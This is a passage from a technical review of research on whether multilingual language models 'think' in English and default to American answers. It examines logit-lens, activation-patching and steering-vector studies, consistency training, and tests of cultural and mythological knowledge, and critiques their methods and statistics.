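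Neither study settles how strong the link is. But English in the middle layers doesn't have to bring an American answer. On the school question, one English-centric model had "April" as its top token, which is a Japanese fact expressed in English.

### When a wrong answer in the middle reaches the user

Research on ordinary facts gives the last claim in the argument some support, because it shows that what happens in a model's middle layers can determine the answer the user reads. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of how models recall facts in different languages, found that models often form an English answer in the middle layers before they translate it. Sometimes that English answer was wrong, and then the final answer was wrong too, even when the researchers improved the translation in the late layers.

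The study's diagnosis, however, is almost the opposite of the internal-language explanation. The models failed because questions in other languages didn't sufficiently activate the process that recalls facts for English questions. The remedy was to strengthen that process, which makes more use of the English route.

That remedy makes sense for a fact that is the same everywhere. When asked for "the highest mountain in our country", a model that works in English could also answer Mount Fuji, as long as it still has the information that the user is probably in Japan when it recalls the answer. If that information is lost, a model that works in Japanese could name the wrong mountain too.

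## Whether the internal language predicts the quality of the answer

If an error in the middle layers can affect the answer, the language of those layers might predict the answer's quality. An English-centric model might answer best when its middle layers stay close to English and worse when they shift towards another language. Most research on this has measured whether answers are correct or agree across languages, which is easier to score than whether they suit the user's country.

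### Keeping to one internal language

Ozaki, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, tested the hypothesis that a model answers better when its internal language stays the same from layer to layer. They applied the logit lens to the second half of each model's layers, and a language-identification program labelled the resulting tokens as English, Japanese or Chinese. They then calculated a consistency score for each language $v$, which simplifies to

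$$\text{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_\ell w_\ell \, \text{KL}_\ell}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}, \qquad w_\ell = P_{\ell,v} + P_{\ell+1,v}$$

Here $P_{\ell,v}$ is the probability of language $v$ at layer $\ell$, and $\text{KL}_\ell$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted next token changes between layer $\ell$ and the layer above it. The sums cover only the steps that end with a language other than $v$ as the most probable. Suppose English has two such steps. The prediction changes by 0.1 at one, where English has a probability of 0.9, and by 0.5 at the other, where its probability is 0.3. The score is (0.09 + 0.15) / 1.2 = 0.20.

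The model's overall score is the lowest of its three language scores, and Ozaki and colleagues treat the language with that score as its internal language. A lower score is supposed to mean a steadier model.

Each question came after a long text meant to disturb the model's internal language. The text described Japan, China or the United States in that country's main language and included an instruction to behave like someone from there. It filled 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the model's maximum input. Four worked examples followed, and then the question, which came from a set of 2,000 per language about geography and culture, such as what the capital of China is. The models were small versions of LLM-jp-3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, with 1 to 1.8 billion parameters.

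For each combination of model, question language and text language, Ozaki and colleagues calculated the correlation between score and accuracy over the five text lengths. If a steady internal language helps, accuracy should fall as the score rises, so the correlations should be close to −1, but they ranged from −0.97 to +0.98. The researchers rejected the hypothesis and concluded that a model can do well without a steady internal language because it adapts to the target language in its last layers.

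### Why the test is weak

Four of the 21 combinations show how little the correlations can tell us. The ranges run from the shortest added text to the longest.

| Model | Questions | Added text | Score | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 | English | English | 0.10 to 0.13 | 22% to 17% | −0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 | English | Japanese | 0.09 throughout | 31% to 27% | −0.94 |
| Gemma 3 | English | English | 0.02 throughout | 29% to 12% | +0.98 |
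| Gemma 3 | Japanese | English | 0.02 throughout | 0% or 1% | +0.90 |

In the last three rows, the score is constant to two decimal places, so the correlation depends on tiny differences. In the first row, the added text was in the same language as the questions. Accuracy may have fallen and the score may have risen simply because the input got longer.

Five points are also too few to estimate a correlation reliably. For Japanese questions with English text, LLM-jp-3 had a correlation of −0.83, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.99 to +0.20. Ozaki and colleagues tested two larger models at only three text lengths. With three points and no real relationship, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.95 about one time in five.

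Accuracy never rose above 2% in eight of the 21 combinations, all of them Japanese or Chinese questions put to Qwen or Gemma. Qwen comes from a Chinese company and got up to 33% right in English, so it is hard to believe that it could answer almost nothing in Chinese. It also translated most Japanese words into English correctly but almost no English words into Japanese. The low scores look more like a problem with marking than a lack of knowledge. Ozaki and colleagues kept only questions with single-token answers, but the three models have different vocabularies, and a Japanese word that is one token for one model may be several for another.

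Without those eight combinations, the results fit the hypothesis better. Nine of the ten remaining correlations for LLM-jp-3 and Qwen are negative, as it predicts, but all three for Gemma are positive. The data are too limited to confirm or reject the hypothesis.

The questions are another weakness. GPT-4o wrote them, and Ozaki and colleagues kept those it answered the same way twice. This filter doesn't remove errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. For example, the expected answer to a question about the current prime minister of Japan is "Kishida", who left office in October 2024, months before the study appeared. The questions also name their country, so even a clear result would be little evidence about the American default.

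The score averages how much the predictions change, so it doesn't show how often the internal language changes. If the predictions change by 0.05 at every step, the score is 0.05 whether the top language switches once or at every layer. A different way of reading the layers might also have identified different languages. Bayazit and colleagues followed two open models through pretraining and found that a lens-based method and their own method, which uses clouds of vectors, seldom agreed on the dominant language.

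The best evidence against the hypothesis is a direct comparison of LLM-jp-3's results on Japanese questions when the added text was at its longest. The model got 24% of the questions right after the Japanese text and only 4% after the English text, but its score, with Japanese as its internal language, was 0.11 in both cases. The English text told the model to think like a native English speaker, so accuracy may have fallen because it gave some of its answers in English, but the score still didn't reflect the drop.

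### Do paths depend on language or on the country's name?

Cho and colleagues used transcoders to trace a model's internal paths and found that these paths depend more on the question's language than on the country the question is about. A transcoder is a second network that approximates one feedforward part of a model using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It breaks down a computation, rather than a vector as a sparse autoencoder does, so researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to features in later layers.

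A path is the set of these contributions, scaled so that their sizes add up to 1. To compare two paths, Cho and colleagues used the weighted Jaccard similarity, where $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the weights of connection $e$ in each path:

$$J = \frac{\sum_e \min(a_e, b_e)}{\sum_e \max(a_e, b_e)}$$

If two paths have 60% of their weight in common and the rest on different connections, the overlap is 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43.

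The model had to complete statements such as "The most famous football player in the UK is". The results for American English fall into a pattern that has little to do with culture:

| Countries compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Both names have one word (Spain, Mexico, China) | 0.43–0.54 |
| Both names have two words (the US, the UK, South Korea, North Korea) | 0.30–0.56 |
| One name of each kind | 0.15–0.19 |

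China overlaps far more with Spain (0.43) than with South Korea (0.17), which would be odd if the figures reflected culture. Similarly, in the Spanish results, South Korea ("Corea del Sur") overlaps more with the United Kingdom ("el Reino Unido", also three words; 0.40) than with the United States ("Estados Unidos"; 0.16).

One likely explanation is that an extra word shifts the position of everything after it, so the same processing looks like a different path. A Korean sentence differs in length and word order from its English translation much more than "Spain" differs from "the UK". Some of the very low overlap between languages could come from sentence form rather than from how the model stores cultural knowledge. Padding the statements to equal length within a language would show how much of the pattern is due to the names.

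Cho and colleagues didn't compare the paths behind right and wrong answers, so their results can't show whether a model answers better when it uses a path specific to the prompt language or one shared with English.

### When the middle layers favour the prompt language

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, did compare internal language with accuracy. They gave three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 multiple-choice questions on reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense. The models answered with a letter. Meanwhile, the logit lens showed how probable the text of the options was in the prompt language and in English translation:

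$$R = \log \frac{p(\text{options in the prompt language})}{p(\text{options in English})}$$

A positive $R$ means that a layer leans towards the prompt language. The middle layers of the smaller models leaned towards English, while those of the largest models leaned more towards the prompt language. This fits Schut and colleagues' suggestion that smaller models have less room for separate representations.

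In languages with a higher $R$, answers were usually less accurate and agreed less with those in other languages. On the common-sense test, which covered ten languages, the correlation between $R$ and accuracy was about −0.9 for all three Qwen models. The link was much weaker for reading comprehension in 122 languages, where the correlation between $R$ and agreement ranged from −0.4 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.0 in the largest.

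These correlations compare languages that differ in many ways. Yoruba, for example, has far less training text than Spanish, which would lower accuracy whatever the internal language. The number of tokens in a word could also affect $R$. Lim and colleagues averaged the probabilities of an option's tokens instead of only multiplying them. Averaging can favour words split into many tokens, because the later tokens are easy to guess from the earlier ones. Languages with little training text tend to have such words, so they could have both a high $R$ and low accuracy without one causing the other.

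Lim and colleagues therefore also changed the internal language directly. They used 50 questions in parallel translation to calculate the average difference between a model's vectors for English and for another language, then added this difference to a layer while the model answered new questions. Pushing the smallest Gemma model towards English made it more accurate, and pushing it away from English made it less accurate. Larger models gained less. Pushing the largest Qwen model towards English made its answers agree more with the English ones on two of the tests, but somewhat reduced its accuracy.

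This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlations, but it concerns questions with the same right answer everywhere. A similar push by Han and colleagues slightly lowered Gemma 3's accuracy on questions about local life. Leaning towards English may therefore help a model with universal questions but slightly harm its answers to local ones. Lim and colleagues warn that using English-centred methods beyond reasoning tasks could reinforce cultural bias.

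*OpenSeal* also found that, of two models, the one with more English in its layers performed better on general tasks. The developers suggest that this model may transfer knowledge between languages more effectively. But the models learned from different text, which could have both improved performance and increased the English in the layers, without one causing the other.

### Training a model to agree with itself

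Agreement between languages is a sensible aim when the model knows who the user is. Resck and colleagues developed a training method for such cases, called C-3PO, which doesn't need anyone to decide the right answer:

1. Ask the model the same multiple-choice question in eight languages, without naming a country.
2. Take the most common answer as the consensus, provided that at least two languages share it and no other answer ties with it.
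3. For each language, pair the consensus with a rejected answer. This is the model's own answer if it differed, and otherwise a random alternative.
4. Train the model to prefer the consensus, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

They also dropped some questions so that the languages that often disagreed wouldn't dominate the training.

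To measure agreement, they adapted Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of language pairs that gave the same answer, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. With four equally popular options, $P_e$ is 0.25, so a model whose answers match in 70% of pairs scores (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. Invalid answers count as disagreements, so a model can't score well by failing to answer the harder questions.

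The table shows agreement and two abilities that training might weaken, each measured before and after training. "Persona match" is how often a model picks the answer for the user's country when told the user's nationality. "Cultural knowledge" is accuracy on questions that name one of the eight countries used in training.

| Model | Agreement | Persona match | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
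| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

Agreement rose in all three models, and usually also when they answered in their own words. But more agreement can come with worse answers, as it did in Llama. A version of the training that gave more weight to languages in which the model was confident recovered most of these losses, bringing Llama's persona match to 48.2% and its cultural knowledge to 67.9%.

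Resck and colleagues link the losses to their earlier finding that local answers become more common in the later layers. This shift towards the country of the prompt language was strongest in Llama, weaker in Gemma and weakest in Qwen, and the losses followed the same order. The researchers suggest that the training had to override more of this shift in Llama and damaged cultural knowledge in doing so. The idea is plausible, but three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and these three also differ in size and language coverage.

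The training questions also don't quite match the aim, because they mention neither a country nor a user. The training therefore teaches the model to ignore the prompt language even when that language may be the only clue to the right answer. Resck and colleagues recommend such training only where a stated persona makes clear which culture is meant. They also leave open whether the training changes the model's internal representations or only the behaviour built on them, so the gain in agreement isn't evidence about the internal language.

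### From correlation to cause

A correlation between internal language and accuracy could arise in at least three ways. The internal language could affect the answer. The amount of training text in a language could affect both the internal language and the answer. Or a gap in what the model has learned could affect the internal language, because a model that hasn't learned an answer spreads its probability over many words, and the lens may then show several languages. In that third case, an unsteady internal language might still be a useful warning that an answer is unreliable, but steadying it wouldn't improve the answer.

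To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change the internal language without changing the question or the model's training, as Lim and colleagues did. Such experiments need a control, because any large change to a vector can disrupt a model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes one, in which researchers add a random vector of the same length and check that it doesn't have the same effect.

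Even a successful intervention may work for a different reason than intended. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) weakened the directions that distinguish languages in the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 and strengthened them in the upper layers, then gave the model school mathematics problems in eleven languages. In the setting with the highest accuracy, correct answers rose from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of responses in the language of the problem fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, so the share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. The best of the 37 settings raised that combined share by only 1.6 percentage points.

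Punglia and colleagues obtained similar gains in accuracy without modifying the layers. Replacing the worked examples in the prompt with English ones raised Qwen's accuracy by 1.8 points on average, although most responses were then no longer in the language of the problem. Even after the researchers completely removed the language directions at a given layer, a newly trained classifier could still identify the language from what was left more than 99.7% of the time.

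The same problem could affect experiments on the American default, because a push towards Japanese could lead a model to write 富士山 (Mount Fuji) merely by making Japanese words more likely. Questions about emergency numbers would avoid this problem. Researchers could push the middle layers towards English, count how many answers change from the local number to 911, and compare that count with the result of a random push of the same size.

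## Knowing a local fact and failing to say it

Pushing a model towards a country can only bring out local answers it has learned. Suppose someone in Ankara asks in Turkish what the most common alcoholic drink is "around here", and the model answers whisky instead of rakı, an aniseed spirit. The model may never have learned what people in Turkey drink. It may have learned this but not treated the question as one about Turkey. Or its middle layers may have produced the answer rakı, but the model failed to output it.

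The user sees the same wrong answer in each case, but the failures behave differently once the question names Turkey:

| Failure | Turkey named, free answer | Turkey named, choice of rakı or whisky | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | Wrong | A guess | More text about Turkey |
| The model has the fact but doesn't select it | Right | Right | Better inference of the user's country |
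| The model selects the fact but doesn't produce it | Wrong | Right | Changes to how the last layers turn the fact into words |

The internal-language explanation is mainly about selection, because it assumes that a model working in English loses the hint provided by the user's writing in Turkish. Researchers also look at a model's vectors to find information that it has but doesn't use. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes methods that locate information in a model from methods that steer the model by changing its vectors.

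### Stating the country

Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much it helps to tell a model where the user lives. Their main test offers two options per question, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. Some questions ask which of two equally popular first names the user probably has, and others ask which of two large cities the user probably lives in. OpenAI's o1 model wrote a third set about food, drink, customs and laws, and a fourth came from an existing test called CulturalBench. The researchers asked every question in English and in the local language, with and without a sentence giving the user's country:

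| | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | Which city do I live in? | I live in Turkey. Which city do I live in? |
| Turkish | The same in Turkish (implicit prompt) | The same in Turkish |

The explicit-implicit gap compares two opposite corners of this grid:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{English, country stated}) - P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{Turkish, no country})$$

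The larger version of each model had a smaller gap. It was 22 percentage points for Gemma 2 27B against 35 for Gemma 2 9B, and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B against 37 for the 8B version.

The two corners differ in language as well as in whether the prompt includes the country, so a model that handles Bengali poorly will have a large gap even if it uses every hint well. This probably contributed to the largest gap, 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali. Aya also gave no valid answer to between 11% and 18% of questions without a stated country, compared with less than 1% for most of the other models.

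Gemma 2 9B picked the local option for 55% to 62% of questions in the four local languages, and for 86% to 91% once the prompt stated the country. Guessing would give 50%, so the prompt language alone had little effect. This looks more like weak use of the language as a cue than a strong preference for American answers, because in English with no country stated, Gemma picked the American option only 60% of the time, and 90% when the user claimed to live in the United States. The preference for American answers was clearest on questions about cities, where Gemma picked the local option only 43% of the time.

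The model scores near 90% when the country is stated, so it has much of the relevant knowledge but doesn't select it otherwise. The knowledge is fairly easy, though, since anyone who has heard of Istanbul can pick it over Chicago for a user in Turkey. With the options provided, the model also doesn't have to recall or write the answer. In LocQA, where models had to supply the answer themselves, naming the country didn't remove all the American answers.

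### Copying a vector between two questions

Activation patching, the method that Dumas and colleagues used to separate language from concept, can show where in the model this selection happens. Veselovsky and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B in three steps:

1. Ask in English for a common name "here", with the options (1) George and (2) Sergey. The model answers 1.
2. Ask the same question in Russian, but label the options A and B.
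3. Copy the vector at the last position from the Russian run into the English run, one layer at a time, and see what the model writes.

The label the model writes helps show what the copied vector contains. If the vector contains a finished answer, the model should write "B", which isn't an option in the English question. If it contains something more general, such as that the user is Russian, the model should write "2".

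Vectors from early layers had little effect, because the later layers processed the English question again and overwrote them. Vectors from late layers made the model write the letter. Vectors from about layer 23 to layer 30 of 42 tended to make the model pick Sergey using the English question's labels. The same layers mattered when the researchers copied a vector from a prompt that stated the country into one that didn't, and the effect was stronger.

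A stated country and the prompt's language appear to act on the answer at the same point in the model, though the language is the weaker signal. This counts against a simple version of the internal-language explanation, in which converting the prompt to English erases the cultural hint in its language. Some of that hint was still present in the middle layers of the Russian run.

However, the copied vector may represent something other than culture. The Russian question is a plain translation, so the options seem to be in the same order in both versions. A vector that represented "the second option" or "Sergey" would therefore also lead the model to write "2". Ruling this out requires a vector derived without using the question it is applied to.

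### Steering towards a country or towards a language

A steering vector meets that requirement, because researchers compute it from one set of prompts and can add it to the model's vectors on another. Veselovsky and colleagues computed theirs much as Han and colleagues did, from the average vectors for prompts that state a country ($D^+$) and for the same prompts without it ($D^-$):

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

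Features that the two sets share, such as being questions about names, largely cancel out, and the remainder should represent the country. While the model answers a question that names no country, the researchers replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes $h$ in the opposite direction.

The table gives the share of local answers from Gemma 2 9B:

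| Questions | No country | Steered, vector from English prompts | Steered, vector from local-language prompts | Steered, vector from name questions only | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 69% | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| First names | 61% | 72% | 74% | 75% | 91% |
| Written by o1 | 56% | 62% | 61% | 64% | 79% |
| CulturalBench | 75% | 78% | 77% | 77% | 86% |

The best steering vector closed about two-thirds of the gap between leaving the country unstated and stating it for cities, and about a third for the questions from o1 and CulturalBench. The researchers chose the layer and strength that scored best for each country, which inflates the steered results unless they did the final scoring on different questions.

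A vector computed only from questions about names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 43% to 67%. The vector can't have contained the answers to the city questions, so it must represent something broader.

The vector from English prompts is the more important result for the internal-language explanation. Both averages behind it come from English text, so the language cancels out and the vector contains nothing that would make the model's wording more Russian. Yet adding it also produced more local answers when the questions were in other languages, and subtracting it produced more American ones. Gemma can evidently switch from an American answer to a Russian one without changing language.

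The researchers also tried something close to the reverse. They took prompts in the local language to which the model had given a local answer, subtracted the English versions, and added the resulting vector to questions in the local language. Unlike the other vector, which pushes the model towards Russia, for example, this one pushes it towards the Russian language.

| Language of the question | No steering | Pushed towards the language | Pushed towards the country |
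|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 63% | 70% | 74% |
| French | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| Russian | 53% | 61% | 79% |
| Turkish | 56% | 65% | 76% |

Pushing the model towards the language added about 7 points on average, and pushing it towards the country added 16. Even the 7 points may not be due to language, because the researchers used only prompts with local answers, and the language vector may have picked up some local culture from them. If the internal language were the main cause of American answers, the language vector should have done better. But the vector may have had little to add because the questions were already in the local language. Applying it to English questions would test that.

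### More than two options

Every question had one American option, so a vector that meant only "not American" would also have produced the steering results. Veselovsky and colleagues raised this objection and tested whether a single vector could move a model towards whichever country its prompt language suggests. For each language, they averaged the vectors of the other countries. Adding this average to Russian questions made Russian answers more common, although it was computed without any Russian prompts.

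They therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each country, so that random guessing would pick the local answer 20% of the time. The averaged vector raised the share of local answers from 29% to 57% in Russian and from 23% to 29% in French.

Avoiding the American option could explain all of the French gain. Suppose the model had picked that option 20% of the time, and the vector made it spread those answers over the other four options in proportion to their existing shares. The French share would rise to 23/0.8, or 29%, as observed. For Russian, this explanation works only if the model had been choosing the American option half the time. The Russian gain is therefore better evidence of a general tendency to follow the prompt language, though the model doesn't fully use it.

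When the prompt named the country and offered five options, Gemma still chose the local answer for 84% to 91% of questions. This is stronger evidence that it knows the local facts, because rejecting the American option is no longer enough to identify the local answer.

### What it costs to name the country

Naming the country is the obvious way to get a model to use a local fact it knows, but it also made the models' stories more similar and more stereotyped. The increase in similarity depended on the language. For Llama 3.1 8B, similarity rose from 0.379 to 0.439 in Turkish but only from 0.243 to 0.246 in English.

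Gemma 2 9B's answers stayed more varied when it was steered than when the prompt named the country. In Russian, for example, similarity was 0.265 with no country, 0.283 with steering and 0.312 with a stated country. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that steering changes less because it adds one vector at a fairly late layer and only to newly written text, while a sentence about the user's home affects the whole computation.

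GPT-4o judged steered stories less stereotyped than those with a stated country in every language except French, and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. Most of these differences are within the margins of error. The exceptions are stereotyping in the English stories (16% against 40%) and faithfulness in the Bengali ones (46% against 18%).

Some published examples suggest that steering is also imprecise. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance and steered towards Turkey, the model described the dabke and placed it in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. When they steered towards Bangladesh, it gave the bharatanatyam, a classical dance from southern India. Asked for a local recipe and steered towards Russia, it gave one for Ukrainian borscht. The vectors moved the model to roughly the right part of the world but not always to the right country.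 Questions with only one option per region can't detect this error.

Other papers describe the same drawback in other remedies. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), which proposes steering with the features of a sparse autoencoder, warns that training a model to fit people's preferences can reduce diverse cultural preferences to a single average. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on a culture brings their answers closer to that culture's majority but makes them substantially less diverse, and so neglects the views of minorities within it. Measuring only local accuracy would show an improvement and miss this loss of diversity.

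### Do models know the names of the gods?

The gap that Veselovsky and colleagues measured concerns selection. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026), a study of mythology, argues that models also select local facts and fail to produce them. The researchers took 27 roles from a standard index of folk tales, such as the sun god, the smith of the gods and the forest spirit. They recorded who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Norse, Finnish, Chinese and Mesopotamian, which gives 270 combinations of role and culture. They then tested 18 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters.

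One of their main tools was a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's vectors. It learns a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each culture $c$, computes a score from the vector $h$, and picks the culture with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

The researchers gave each model a sentence such as "Ilmarinen embodies the role of smith of the gods" and trained the probe on the vectors for the name. At the best layer, the probe identified the right culture for 79% of the names on average. This shows that the vectors contain information about the culture in a simple form, but not whether the model uses it, because the probe never changes the model.

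They also asked the models directly. In a multiple-choice version, the ten options were the figures that fill the same role in the ten traditions, and the models picked the right one 67% of the time. When the models had to write the name themselves, they got 26% of the combinations right. A combination counted as right if the models gave the correct name for at least three of five wordings of the question.

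In every model, the most common outcome was that the probe identified the culture but the free answer was wrong, which happened in 65% of combinations on average. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent the cultures well and that the failure occurs when the last layers turn the representation into words. If so, more training text about Finland would help less than changes to how models produce answers.

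### Recognizing a name and recalling it

The tests differ in what they give and what they ask for:

| Test | Given | To be found | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only spelling | Name | Culture | 0.60 |
| Probe | Name and role | Culture | 0.79 |
| Multiple choice | Culture, role and ten names | Which name | 0.67 |
| Free answer | Culture and role | Name | 0.26 |

The probe classifies Ilmarinen as Finnish from the vectors of a sentence that already contains his name, but to answer the free question, the model must produce the name after being told that the tradition is Finnish. Many people could identify the name as Finnish when they hear it without being able to name any Finnish god. A correct probe result and a wrong free answer therefore don't show that the model could recall the name but failed to write it.

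A classifier can also achieve much of the probe's success from spelling alone. One that saw only short sequences of letters, with no language model, scored 0.60. The multiple-choice test has the same weakness, because all ten figures fill the same role and the model only has to spot which name is Finnish. The average of 0.67 is not far above what spelling alone can achieve. Five of the 18 models did better at multiple choice than the probe did on their vectors. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, scored 0.95 against 0.69. So the probe's score is evidently not an upper limit on what a model knows, and these results don't fit Chelombitko and colleagues' description of the scores as a chain in which information is lost between representation, selection and production.

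If a dominant tradition were crowding out the right name, models should often give the same wrong name, such as Zeus, however the question was worded. When all five wordings failed, all five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. This test is strict, since a wrong name given 40% of the time would appear in all five answers only about 1% of the time. But the researchers also describe the typical wrong answers as refusals, hedges and plausible figures from the right tradition, which is how a model would behave if it understood which culture the question was about but couldn't recall the name.

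The best evidence of one tradition displacing another comes from the multiple-choice questions about Rome, where models chose the Greek figure in 49% of their errors. But at least five of the 27 roles have the same name in the Greek and Roman lists: Apollo, Prometheus, Orpheus, Semele and Deucalion. Unless the researchers removed the duplicates, a model that was given Apollo twice as an option had to guess which one counted as Roman.

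The answer key may have lowered the free-answer scores a little. For the Japanese "realm of the dead", it lists Izanami, who rules the underworld, so a model that correctly named the realm, Yomi, would be marked wrong. For the Chinese goddess of love, it lists Yue Lao, a male figure whose name it translates as "Old Man under the Moon". These entries matter less in the multiple-choice test, where the listed name is the only Japanese or Chinese option. They can account for only a small part of the 41-point drop between the two tests.

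The researchers also ran two experiments on the models' internal layers. In the first, they used the logit lens and found that the right name was the most likely next word for fewer than 5% of combinations until the last 12% of layers. If the middle layers had selected the right name and the last ones had suppressed it, it should have appeared earlier, although the lens may miss names in a format it can't read. In the second, they copied vectors between questions about different traditions, using only about 20 pairs per model, and found the strongest effect near the end of the network. This result doesn't show where the model loses the right answer, because late vectors contain the word the model is about to write, as the letter "B" shows in the experiment with George and Sergey.

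A hint would separate the possibilities better. If a model fails to name the Finnish smith but succeeds when given the first letter, I, and the same kind of hint doesn't help with invented gods, then it has stored the name but has trouble retrieving it. If hints make no difference, it probably never learned to get from the role to the name.

### The same question in two languages

Chelombitko and colleagues also asked about each tradition in a living language linked to it, such as Italian for Roman mythology or Hindi for Indian. They used five wordings in that language and five in English. A model's success on one wording correlated at 0.57 with its success on another in the same language, but at only 0.29 with its success on a wording in the other language. The researchers infer that models can recall partly different sets of facts when asked in English and in the local language.

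This is at least partly true, but poor reading ability would produce the same pattern. A model that understands little Finnish will fail most of the Finnish wordings together while still answering some of the English ones, which raises the correlation within a language and lowers it between languages. The researchers argue that poor reading can't explain their result because it would raise the correlation within a language. But that result is the difference between the two correlations, which poor reading widens.

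Tiny Aya, a small model that covers most of the languages in the test, had a gap of 0.19, compared with an average of 0.27. Reading ability may therefore explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Translation could also contribute, because a language model helped translate the questions into seven of the languages, and native speakers didn't check those translations.

### Countries that overlap inside the model

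In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) use a method called CultureScope to trace the problem to an earlier stage, the representation itself. In one of their examples, GPT-4 was asked how retired men in Azerbaijan spend their time and answered chess, which is plausible for much of the former Soviet Union but isn't specific to Azerbaijan. They call this cultural flattening.

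To look for it inside Llama 3.1, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, they had each model answer everyday questions about 14 countries. They added together the vectors for the nouns and verbs in its answer and inserted the sum into a second prompt, which asked the model to list cultural knowledge. After removing items unrelated to the question, they had a list for each country, with a weight $\sigma$ for each item. The flattening score from country $t$ to country $s$ adds up the weights of the items that $s$ also has, leaving out the set $U$ of items that every country has:

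$$F(t \to s) = \sum_{k \notin U} \sigma_t(k) \cdot [\, k \text{ is also on the list for } s \,]$$

If 60% of the weight on Azerbaijan's list belongs to items that are also on Russia's, and none of them is on every list, the score is 0.6.

Scores were high for Western countries and others whose languages have plenty of text. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models represent less documented cultures partly through dominant ones. But an item counts in full even if it appears only once on the other country's list, so a country with a long list will overlap with more countries. The United States may well have a long list simply because the models know a lot about it. Some overlap is also accurate, since people in Greece and Spain share many foods and pastimes.

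The same researchers wrote multiple-choice questions with tempting wrong options. A question about a popular family game in China offered yutnori, a Korean game, in one version and Monopoly in another. Models were less prone to these confusions for countries with little text in their language, which the researchers attributed to the models knowing too little about those countries. Stating the country or applying a steering vector would not supply the missing facts.

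Chelombitko and colleagues regard the two studies as compatible, because one model could mix cultures in its representations and also fail to produce names it encodes. They also point out that the tasks differ, since everyday customs overlap between neighbouring countries while most gods belong to one tradition. The probe is also a weak test of entanglement, because it can succeed by finding a single difference between Finnish and Norse names even if the model mixes up everything else about them.

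CulTrace, a later version of CultureScope, tracks which culture a model represents at each layer. It uses a decoder, a second model trained to describe a vector in words. The questions were in English and named their country. In Llama 8B, the right country first appeared around layer 13 on average for China and the United States, but not until about layer 22 for Algeria. Before that, the decoder often named a wider region, such as North Africa for Algeria or the Middle East for Iran. The steering vectors that produced a Levantine dance for Turkey may also have captured only the wider region.

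When the decoder named a wrong culture for Llama, it most often named Japan, whichever country the question was about. The United States was among the five most common errors for seven of the nine other countries, and it was the usual error in Gemma. The decoder may tend to output "Japan" when a vector contains little about any country, so these errors may not all come from Llama. But if Llama's middle layers favoured America because they favoured English, Japan shouldn't be the most common error.

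## Whether asking in the local language gives better access to local knowledge

Even when a question names the country it is about, studies disagree about whether it is better to ask in the local language or in English. Ying and colleagues put everyday questions about Indonesia to eight models, which scored 15.7 percentage points higher on average in Indonesian than in English. But when Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, gave Llama 2 exam questions on language and social science, it did better in every language if they first translated the questions into English.

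Both results can be right, because the language of a question affects the answer in two ways. Most models understand English better than Indonesian, which favours asking in English. They may also have learned many facts about Indonesia from Indonesian text and recall them more easily in that language. Accuracy reflects both effects, so a model can score higher in English even if Indonesian gives it better access to the facts. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately in *The Masked Advantage*.

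### Three gaps

They tested 79 models in 13 languages, from Chinese and French to Nepali and Telugu, with two sets of multiple-choice questions. The culture-specific set came from local exams and similar sources. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these questions into English, and native speakers removed any that didn't depend on local knowledge. The culture-agnostic set was 2,058 questions from Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test in English. Each model answered both sets in English and in the local language, which gives three gaps:

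| Gap | Calculation | What it should measure |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalGap | Local language minus English, culture-agnostic questions | Proficiency in the language |
| LocalGap | Local language minus English, culture-specific questions | Proficiency and access to local knowledge |
| KnowledgeGap | LocalGap minus GlobalGap | Access to local knowledge |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the gaps from abilities rather than from percentages of correct answers. They used the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

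$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

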